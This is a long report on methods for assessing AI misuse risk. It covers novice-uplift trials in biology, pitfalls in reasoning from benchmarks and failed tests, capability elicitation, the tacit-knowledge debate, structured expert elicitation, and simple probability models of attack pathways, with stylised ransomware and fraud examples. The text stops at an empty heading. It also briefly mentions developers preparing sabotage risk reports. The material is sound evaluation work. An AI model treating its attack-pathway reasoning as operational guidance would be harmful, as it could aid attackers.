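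Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using each large trial to find exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those points into cheap tests that researchers could run on every new model. The choice of DNA pieces in the Active Site trial would be an obvious candidate, since researchers now know the correct answer and the kinds of question that novices asked.

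## Errors in reasoning from test results to risk

Even a well-run test can lead to a bad conclusion about risk. Its result applies to the particular people, tasks and models tested, so an analyst needs further assumptions to draw conclusions about harm in the world. People often leave those assumptions unstated.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort evidence about malicious use by the question it helps to answer.

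| Kind of evidence | Question | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | The threat deserves further study | Whether anyone would gain by using the system |
| Performance | How well, reliably and cheaply does it do this, compared with other tools? | An estimate of uplift under test conditions | Whether real threat actors would use it, and how defenders would respond |
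| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Certain actors have done so, for certain purposes | Misuse that nobody detected, and what newer models will change |

People often treat plausible answers from an AI model as evidence that it would help someone cause harm. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the media, but the students had not compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so the results could not show that chatbots had made anyone more dangerous.

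Evidence that a model performs a task well also doesn't establish that anyone will misuse it. Researchers in one field experiment sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often. Someone who wanted to fake public opinion could therefore expect replies, but the experiment could not show whether anyone would try. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the most informative experiment would be unethical, because researchers would have to give a new model to real propagandists and observe how they used it.

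Observed use can correct wrong guesses about attackers. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviet Union would use public encryption code to break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities. But investigators see only the misuse they catch, and collecting more of these cases helps little if undetected misuse is different.

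### Beating experts on a benchmark

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. Such results invite the following argument:

1. The model beats experts on the benchmark.
2. The benchmark measures the abilities that experts use in the dangerous work.
3. A novice can get equally good answers from the model.
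4. A novice who has a good answer can carry it out.
5. Novices with the model can therefore do what experts do.

Benchmarks often fail to measure the abilities that matter. The model may have seen some of the answers in training, or it may exploit quirks in the questions, such as the correct option being the longest. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that answers 60% of a set of questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind. But even when a benchmark is free of these flaws, the score may not predict performance on real tasks, which are not drawn from the same set.

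Whether novices can get equally good answers depends on the task. On the written virology test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI outscored experts. But specialists write most benchmark questions in technical language, while novices in a laboratory have to work out what to ask themselves. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

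The argument from high test scores to high risk is weakest in assuming that novices can carry out good advice. Active Site chose its models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but very few of the people who used them completed the core tasks. This objection is much weaker when the whole task takes place on a computer, because an AI agent can carry out its own advice. A high score on realistic hacking tasks is therefore better evidence of danger than a high score on laboratory questions.

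Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring how well people do alone, how well the model does alone and how well they do together. A benchmark usually measures only the model alone, while uplift is the difference between how well people do with the model and without it.

Low benchmark scores used to be more informative about risk than high scores are now. METR notes that until recently developers could help rule out risks by showing that models did worse than experts. They can no longer do so, because models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. This removes a reason for reassurance, but it does not prove that the models are dangerous.

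### Finding no significant difference

The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI gave no uplift because the laboratory trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks. That conclusion follows only if the trial would probably have detected any uplift large enough to matter, and if its conditions resembled those a threat actor would face.

The trial was too small to meet the first condition. Four of 77 people with AI finished, compared with five of 76 in the internet group, which had no AI. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for the trial's statistical test to give a P value below 0.05. Twelve would have given about 0.064. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, the AI group would have had about ten successes on average, and a result of ten would not have been statistically significant.

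The researchers had planned for about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, to finish. Four did, which is far too few to be explained by chance if the true rate was 40%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give most novices an expert's abilities in the laboratory, but very weak evidence about whether the models doubled a low success rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test to support a claim of no important difference. Before the trial, researchers state the largest uplift they would consider harmless, then test whether the data exclude anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern. The laboratory trial is reassuring by that standard, because its 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates ends at 2.62, but it is not reassuring if a doubling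 would be a concern, because it does not rule one out. Fivefold seems a lax standard for mass-casualty weapons, since doubling the chance of a catastrophe also doubles the expected deaths.

They also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, which would be expensive. If the control group completed the task at the same rate as the internet group, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

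Small numbers can also exaggerate uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as a ratio, which is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has created a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny. But a single lucky success in the AI group and none in the other would give the same ratio, so researchers should report the counts as well.

It is also unclear how closely the trial matched a real attempt. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which probably made success easier than it would be for a real actor. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home, and had no special tools to help them use the models. METR considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects.

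### Failing a test

GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that, with this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. An evaluator who concluded from the first score that the model lacked the ability would have been wrong.

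A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the test covers that ability and the testers got the model's best performance. Trying to get that performance is called capability elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or further training. Goldstein and Sastry cite research in which telling a model to take a deep breath improved its performance. They point out that testers have no clear way to know when they have tried hard enough.

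The gains from better elicitation vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's performance on one test of AI research. On a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 55% at its lowest effort setting and 65% at its highest. But a revised prompt raised its score on a software engineering benchmark only from 80.8% to 81.4%. Testers cannot tell from a low score whether better elicitation would raise it a lot or only slightly.

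Test results are lower bounds on a model's abilities, because the model can do at least what it has done in a test and may be able to do more. This is the basis for Krueger's remark, which Zhang quotes, that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The first half of the remark is slightly too strong, because a successful test proves only an ability, and whether that ability is dangerous depends on the rest of the threat pathway.

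A failed test can still be useful evidence about misuse. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a person can only misuse abilities that people can elicit. If testers are better at eliciting abilities than a threat actor and still fail, the actor will probably fail too. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by training it for the dangerous task. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.6 without safeguards and counted the scores of every version when assessing what the model could do.

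The conclusion should then name the actor. For example, if testers with more skill, money and access than the lone swindler could not get the assistant to run a convincing scam, he probably can't either. Their failure is little evidence of what a state agency could do. The argument is also much weaker when anyone can download the model's weights, because attackers then have much the same access as the testers and can keep trying for years. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to get the model's best performance, so even this limited argument needs evidence that the testers were better than the attacker.

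Testers can allow a margin for error by treating a near miss as a possible success. Goldstein and Sastry suggest basing this margin on how much models typically improve with better tools or further training.

### Being unable to rule a danger out

If failed tests can't prove that an ability is absent, developers may never be able to rule it out. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Some people would go further and argue as follows:

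1. Nobody can rule out that the model would give dangerous help to threat actors.
2. The resulting harm could be catastrophic.
3. Developers should treat any catastrophic danger that they cannot rule out as present.
4. They should therefore treat this danger as present.

The rule in the third premise is too broad. Tests can't completely rule out hidden abilities in any model, so a developer who followed the rule consistently would have to treat a weak model like a very strong one. The rule then wouldn't help anyone decide which models need more protection.

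Treating the danger as present can also obscure why nobody could rule it out. One reason for Anthropic's doubts was that Opus 4.6 had done better than earlier models on a range of biology tests. Another was the company's limited understanding of the threat actors and the abilities they would need, which better tests of the model would not improve. That understanding was limited partly by restrictions on access to information.

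Despite its uncertainty, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial with experts, the model helped participants slightly less than its predecessor had, and it made critical errors that led to unworkable plans. This is reasonable evidence, but as is usual with evidence from a model's failures, better elicitation might have avoided some of the errors.

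A more defensible argument considers how likely the danger is and what a precaution would cost. Suppose the writing assistant might enable a new kind of fraud that would cost victims £100 million, and that a £500,000 safeguard would halve the losses. If the chance of the fraud is 2%, the safeguard prevents £1 million of losses on average, so the developer should buy it. If the chance is 0.2%, it prevents only £100,000 on average and is not worth its price, even though the developer still cannot rule out the fraud.

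Uncertainty can also justify preparing a safeguard before there is enough evidence to require it. METR distinguishes between when developers should start work on safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. Filters for dangerous requests probably take months to build, and using them early gives developers a chance to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic took a similar approach to another danger, the automation of AI research. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this precaution would not depend on a difficult judgement about whether the model had crossed a threshold.

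### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about biological tests concerns tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops people, and whether AI makes that obstacle meaningfully smaller.

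Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that threat assessments overrate written information. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme, where a facility in Kazakhstan took five years to produce an anthrax weapon despite having detailed protocols and samples from the institute that developed it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the original scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took years of testing.

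On this view, AI instructions are just more written information. A novice cannot tell whether they are right, and even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no single person has all of it. This shared knowledge is especially hard to build up in covert programmes, because secrecy makes it harder for members to learn from one another. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly under supervision.

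Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply for SecureBio that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure on time and recognise common faults takes weeks to months in their estimate, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

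In support, they point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, because most students have teachers, and people who choose to study biology may be unusually good at it.

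The two sides are partly talking about different things. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discusses whole weapons programmes, including large-scale production and delivery, while Jia and colleagues discuss laboratory procedures. Basic techniques could be easy to learn and a complete weapon still very hard to make. The main dispute is whether the feared harm requires the difficult later stages. An analyst has to answer that for a particular pathway and actor, and a general claim about tacit knowledge will not settle it.

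The Active Site trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which fits SecureBio's view. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor. Few people in either group completed the harder tasks, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, although bad advice explains some of those failures. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND calculated that 41% of people with a workable plan for assembling DNA succeeded, so practical skill was not an absolute barrier, though most of those people still failed.

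Trials could separate the two views better if they distinguished failures caused by bad advice from failures caused by poor practical skill. If novices with correct advice still usually failed at harmless laboratory tasks, while similar people with a mentor succeeded, tacit knowledge would be a strong barrier at that stage. If the novices caught up after a few weeks of practice, SecureBio's estimates of learning times would look right. Such a trial would not test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about teams and organisations, which concern how people combine many stages of work. She recommends observing scientists who use AI in real experiments to see what problems they meet and how they solve them. This would be useful evidence about experts but would not show how quickly a novice could learn.

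### Mistaking one step for the whole pathway

A model can clearly help with one step but make little difference to the final outcome. In the laboratory trial, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a rate about 1.25 times as high. If AI had helped only with that step, and the same proportion of those who succeeded had gone on to finish, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 8%, or roughly one more person in a group of 76.

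Even the full sequence of tasks covered only part of a pathway, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises assessments that consider only how AI might help someone design a biological agent, because a designed agent is not yet a weapon and could fail at any later stage. According to a University of Cambridge article on AI-enabled biological threats, AI's usefulness depends on the stage, the actor and the actor's ability to absorb new knowledge. AI may well affect design, according to the article, but moving from design to physical testing is a major obstacle.

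Help with one step matters a great deal when that step is what stops the actor. For example, a swindler who has bank accounts but cannot write a believable letter may need only the assistant's help. It is also a mistake to conclude from a model's failure at one step that the whole pathway is safe, because the actor may already have the missing skill or may be able to get it from someone else.

### Results that expire

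Findings that a model cannot do something go out of date much faster than findings that it can, because later models will usually pass the tests it passed and the next release may also pass some that it failed. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial found that the models of 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025. The claim that "AI does not help novices much in the laboratory" therefore needs a date and the names of the models.

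A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because other people may take months to develop tools that make the model more useful. Tests can become obsolete too. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every problem in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks when given 30 attempts at each, so a later model could be much more capable and score almost the same. Anthropic said its existing benchmarks could no longer track its models' progress in cyber abilities.

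The results for people without AI should last longer. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with only the internet. METR considers the trial's estimate of this useful for interpreting later studies, even though the models it tested are now old. If a new trial found that 20% of novices could finish with AI, researchers could compare that with the earlier internet-only rate of about 7%. To be confident, they would still need a new internet-only group, because the participants, the tasks and the internet might have changed.

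Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to estimate uplift between trials. Researchers would fit a formula relating benchmark scores to measured uplift for models already used in trials. They could then apply it to a new model's scores, and run another trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift was high. This would be much faster than repeating every trial, but there are still very few large trials from which to estimate the formula. The formula would also stop working as models approached full marks on the benchmarks, because their scores could hardly rise even if the uplift did.

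## What domain experts contribute and how their judgement is collected

Trials and crime records supply some of the numbers in a threat model, but nobody has measured many of the others. For example, no record shows how many criminal groups would attempt a given attack if a better AI model made it easier. Analysts have to ask experts for these estimates, and the value of the answers depends on which experts they choose and how they ask the questions.

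### Five jobs for experts

A phrase such as "we consulted experts" could refer to any of five jobs, which call for different people.

| Job | Useful expertise | Example from the letter fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing and pruning scenarios | How attackers choose targets and methods, and what is technically possible | Would swindlers write letters when they could telephone? |
| Checking baselines | Past cases, and the gaps in the records of them | How many pensioners paid false bills before AI? |
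| Estimating uplift | The field, AI models, and practice in giving probabilities | How many more would pay if a model wrote the letters? |
| Testing a model by hand | Skill at the task and at getting good work from AI models | Can the assistant write a convincing bill? |
| Judging results | Enough practical experience to spot work that only looks good | Would this bill fool a wary pensioner? |

Technical specialists and people who study attackers know different things. A programmer can judge whether a piece of malicious software would work, but may not know whether a gang would use it when easier methods earn just as much. Police investigators, criminologists and threat intelligence analysts (who track hacking groups) are better placed to judge that, though they may not know what the latest models can do. A panel made up only of engineers may therefore overestimate how likely clever attacks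 are.

SaferAI divided the work this way for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Four security experts with complementary backgrounds helped choose and refine nine scenarios, and the researchers dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. One specialist reviewed each baseline, and the researchers usually accepted the reviewers' suggestions. Nine experts then estimated uplift for one of the scenarios.

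Reviewing a finished baseline is quicker than building one, but a reviewer may simply accept its numbers. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers for this. They falsified three of twelve probabilities for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, and rewrote the reasons to match.

| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
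|---|---|---|---|
| Running software on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates, each time in the right direction. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, but one reviewer is limited evidence for that. They had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he had reason to look for them. The paper gives his comments only on the false estimates, so it is unclear how often he objected to genuine ones. He also called one figure only "a little high", although the researchers had raised it by 35 percentage points. A stronger test would use several reviewers, give no warning and count objections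 to genuine estimates.

### The IDEA protocol

For estimating uplift, SaferAI used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It grew out of requests from the Australian Government for help with biosecurity decisions, according to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. IDEA is a version of the older Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see how the rest of the group answered, and then answer again. It has four steps:

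1. Investigate: each expert studies the questions and answers them alone. Experts may consult anyone except the other participants.
2. Discuss: the organisers show everyone the anonymised answers, and a facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second private answer, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the analysts combine the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging them.

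The experts do not have to agree at any point. They use the discussion to share evidence and uncover misunderstandings, which can be large. In one exercise described in the guide, experts predicted the density of a destructive starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave a figure of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. Three experts changed their answers after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

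For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in a fixed order:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The best guess comes third because people who start with it tend to stay close to it when they set the limits. Asking for the extremes first makes them consider how the value could be unusually low or high. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits, such as 0% and 100% for a probability. The confidence scale starts at 50% because anyone less sure than that believes the truth probably lies outside their own range, which Hemming and colleagues say is rarely what experts mean.

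Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analysts have to convert the ranges to the same level before comparing them. Suppose they ask an expert how many of every 100 pensioners who reply to a false bill will pay it. Her best guess is 20, and she is 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 40. To turn this into an 80% range, the analysts multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 80/60. Her lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 80/60, or about 7, and her upper limit 20 + 20 × 80/60, or about 47. She can then change her answer in the second round if the wider range doesn't match what she believes.

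The guide recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people, because groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members and some people drop out. It advises asking at most 15 to 20 questions a day. It also suggests holding back background data until after the first round, so that experts do not all start from the same figure. That advice is hard to follow when the question is about uplift, because experts can't estimate an improvement on a baseline they haven't seen.

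Groups can also use IDEA to look for scenarios. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted issues they thought might become important, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again.

### Effects on overconfidence

Most people give ranges that are too narrow. When they say they are 90% sure that a range contains the true value, it typically does only about half the time. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four-part question in three studies of epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but much less so than people in earlier research.

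Two of the studies suggest that the four-part question works better than a three-part version in which the organisers set the confidence level. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues estimated the advantage at 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so it could be large or close to zero.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) later tested the whole protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They had 76 people in eight groups predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and fish catches, and later compared the predictions with the results. In a typical group, the averaged 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Only 13 questions could be scored, so this gain amounts to one more correct range per group. There was also no control group, and people might have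 improved just by taking a second look at their answers.

The reef study offers stronger evidence about whom to invite. Participants' years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict their accuracy. Women's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, partly because women gave wider ranges, yet participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished the exercise. Research cited in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also found that more confident people were no more accurate on average.

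An organiser who cannot tell in advance who will judge well should therefore recruit a varied group and average its answers. But the reef participants predicted things that scientists measure regularly. Nobody has a comparable set of measured answers for AI misuse, so using the protocol there assumes that it works equally well.

### SaferAI's two expert studies

SaferAI first tried the method in a pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at creating malicious software with an AI model's help. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, and described the model by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The experts estimated the chance at 30% to 35% with the models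 of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges.

Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Opinions differed widely. The researchers excluded two people's answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both had misread the question. A main purpose of the discussion is to clear up such misreadings, but the workshop allowed only five minutes for it per task.

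The main study, published in December 2025, gave participants far more time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a record in the field or experience of similar studies, and nine took part. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, they estimated ten quantities, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at various steps and the damage per attack. They estimated each quantity for five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, so an expert who revised everything in the second round would have supplied 400 numbers. Murray and colleagues say that one such model can take up to a month of part-time work.

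The researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, since disagreement gives an expert some reason to doubt their best guess. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the disagreement grew, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

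Some of the experts were therefore nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but it doesn't measure accuracy. An expert who knew something the others didn't would be right to stay confident, and would get a low score for it. As *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges, all nine could be far from the truth.

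Two odd answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert estimated that a quantity would be only a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability, which implies that a model able to solve the hardest task would help no more than one able to solve only the easiest. Either answer could reflect a real opinion, but a facilitator should check with the expert before averaging it with the rest.

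The experts also disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the gap grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

### AI-simulated experts

SaferAI had nine human experts estimate uplift for only one of its nine scenarios, which involved ransomware, because covering all nine would have required thousands of estimates. It used simulated experts for the rest, giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and having it answer as each of them. SaferAI then compared the model's answers with the human experts' answers on the ransomware scenario.

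| | Simulated experts compared with humans |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Amounts, such as numbers of attackers | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Variation between experts | Smaller |
| Effect of harder benchmark tasks | Sometimes a lower estimate for a more capable AI |

The close match on probabilities is encouraging, but it shows only that the model can reproduce what these nine people thought about one scenario. If they were wrong, the simulated experts were wrong in the same way. In an earlier comparison, the simulated answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. This is weaker support than it sounds because both groups had seen the same information.

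Low estimates of amounts greatly reduce the estimate of total risk because the risk model multiplies them together. If a simulated expert puts both the number of attackers and the damage per attack 70% below the human figure, the product is 91% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. This comparison can't establish which were closer to the truth.

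All five simulated experts were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared the same blind spots. The smaller variation in their estimates therefore doesn't amount to agreement among five separate experts. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve their answers, although it usually helps human groups.

These results justify using simulated experts for preparation. An analyst could test a questionnaire on them to find confusing questions, or use their rough answers to decide which quantities deserve a human expert's time. The results do not justify using them instead of humans to estimate amounts, or reporting the narrow spread of their answers as the uncertainty about the risk. SaferAI had one human expert check all the simulated values for implausible ones, but that reviewer was open to the same temptation to accept the values shown. Newer models may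 do better, but anyone who uses one will have to repeat the comparison.

### Mistakes in choosing and reading experts

SaferAI describes its nine experts as a convenience sample, meaning people who were willing and available. Their selection is a bigger problem than their number, since small groups did well in the reef case. Of the 43 people SaferAI approached, 34 did not take part, and those who had a month to spare for AI risk may have been more worried about it than the others. Organisers can partly check for this by putting one or two short questions to the people who decline.

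Experts also get questions outside their field. Someone who analyses malicious software may have no better idea than a journalist of how many gangs will exist next year. Hemming and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of a subject, the ability to apply it to new situations, and the ability to express it in numbers. A distinguished career is good evidence only of the knowledge. This may partly explain why the small group of virologists did worse than superforecasters at predicting the results of the Active Site trial. One remedy is to let experts skip questions. Another is to pair them with forecasters, as SaferAI did by having superforecasters run the discussion.

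Experts can agree because they share evidence, but they may also have copied one another or started from the same number. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates that a certain level of AI help would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. Their agreement is some reassurance, but much less than if they had reached those figures without seeing Righetti's.

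The same doubt applies to the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey. Their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The results were a good reason to revise their estimates, but seeing one another's predictions could have narrowed the range even if the forecasters learned nothing from them.

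A developer that commissions experts can influence their judgement without asking for a particular answer. It chooses whom to invite, which version of the model they test and what they may publish, and an expert who hopes for more work may hesitate to report an unwelcome finding. Employees face even more pressure. Their estimates can still be useful, as they may be the only people who know the system well, but readers need to know who chose and paid the panel.

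The IDEA guide recommends that participants answer under code names and that organisers publish every second-round estimate alongside the average, so that dissenting answers remain visible. In its pilot, SaferAI also put people from the same organisation into different groups. These measures don't help if the developer has invited only people who share its view.

### Forecasts about AI and biology

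The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

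AI has since met that condition or come close to it. In its review for winter 2025–26, NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, noted that leading models already outscore individual virologists on such a test. Matching the best team is harder, but Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute observe that AI's benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

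In the Active Site trial, by contrast, AI helped novices less than most forecasters expected. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast models would improve at written tests and overestimated how much those models would help beginners in a laboratory. Two comparisons are limited evidence, but they are a reason to be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI passes this test, the risk will be five times as high". Forecasters who raised their estimate to 1.5% may have assumed a closer link between the test and the danger than there is.

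The institute's later survey fits that reading. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though models were by then outscoring virologists. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because the mix of respondents differed and the later one also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Respondents to the later survey also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

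Waiting until 2028 will not show who was right, because a year without an outbreak would be almost equally likely whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

Researchers can score experts on related questions that can be answered sooner. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results on 12 questions. Before learning those results, this group had put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, somewhat below the overall median, but its members disagreed widely. Experts who were right about novices in a laboratory evidently still disagreed about the rest of the pathway. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before uplift trials begin, which would show within months whether their experts' estimates were accurate.

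## Putting numbers on a pathway

An analyst who has estimates for the actors, the steps and the losses can multiply them to get a figure for the whole risk. Murray and colleagues use four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many years, so an expected 0.2 successes a year is one success every five years. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts per actor because AI can change one without the other. A better model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, or let the same people try more often.

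### From steps to a chance of success

If an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

P(success) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If the attacker can try several alternatives and needs only one to work, the analyst multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

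The formula for alternatives assumes that they succeed or fail independently. Sometimes an attacker can try only one, perhaps because the attempt would expose them. SaferAI has a separate rule for those cases.

Suppose an attack has three required steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. If an AI model raises the first two probabilities to 0.9 but does not help with the third step, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. However good the model gets at the first two steps, the chance cannot exceed 10% while the third probability stays at 0.1. A model that raised only the third probability to 0.9 would help the attacker more, bringing the chance to 18%.

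Now suppose there are 100 actors, each making 0.1 attempts a year (one every ten years), and each success costs victims £50,000.

| | No AI | AI helps with two steps | AI helps and the number of actors doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Expected harm a year | £10,000 | £40,500 | £81,000 |
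| Chance of at least one success in a year | 18% | 57% | 82% |

Doubling the number of actors doubles the expected harm, whatever the other figures are. An analyst who measured only the chance of success would find that AI had roughly quadrupled the risk, when the increase was about eightfold. The chance of at least one success rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%. That chance is probably the better measure for a mass-casualty attack, where one success could be a disaster, while expected harm suits a crime that people commit every day.

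### Monte Carlo simulation

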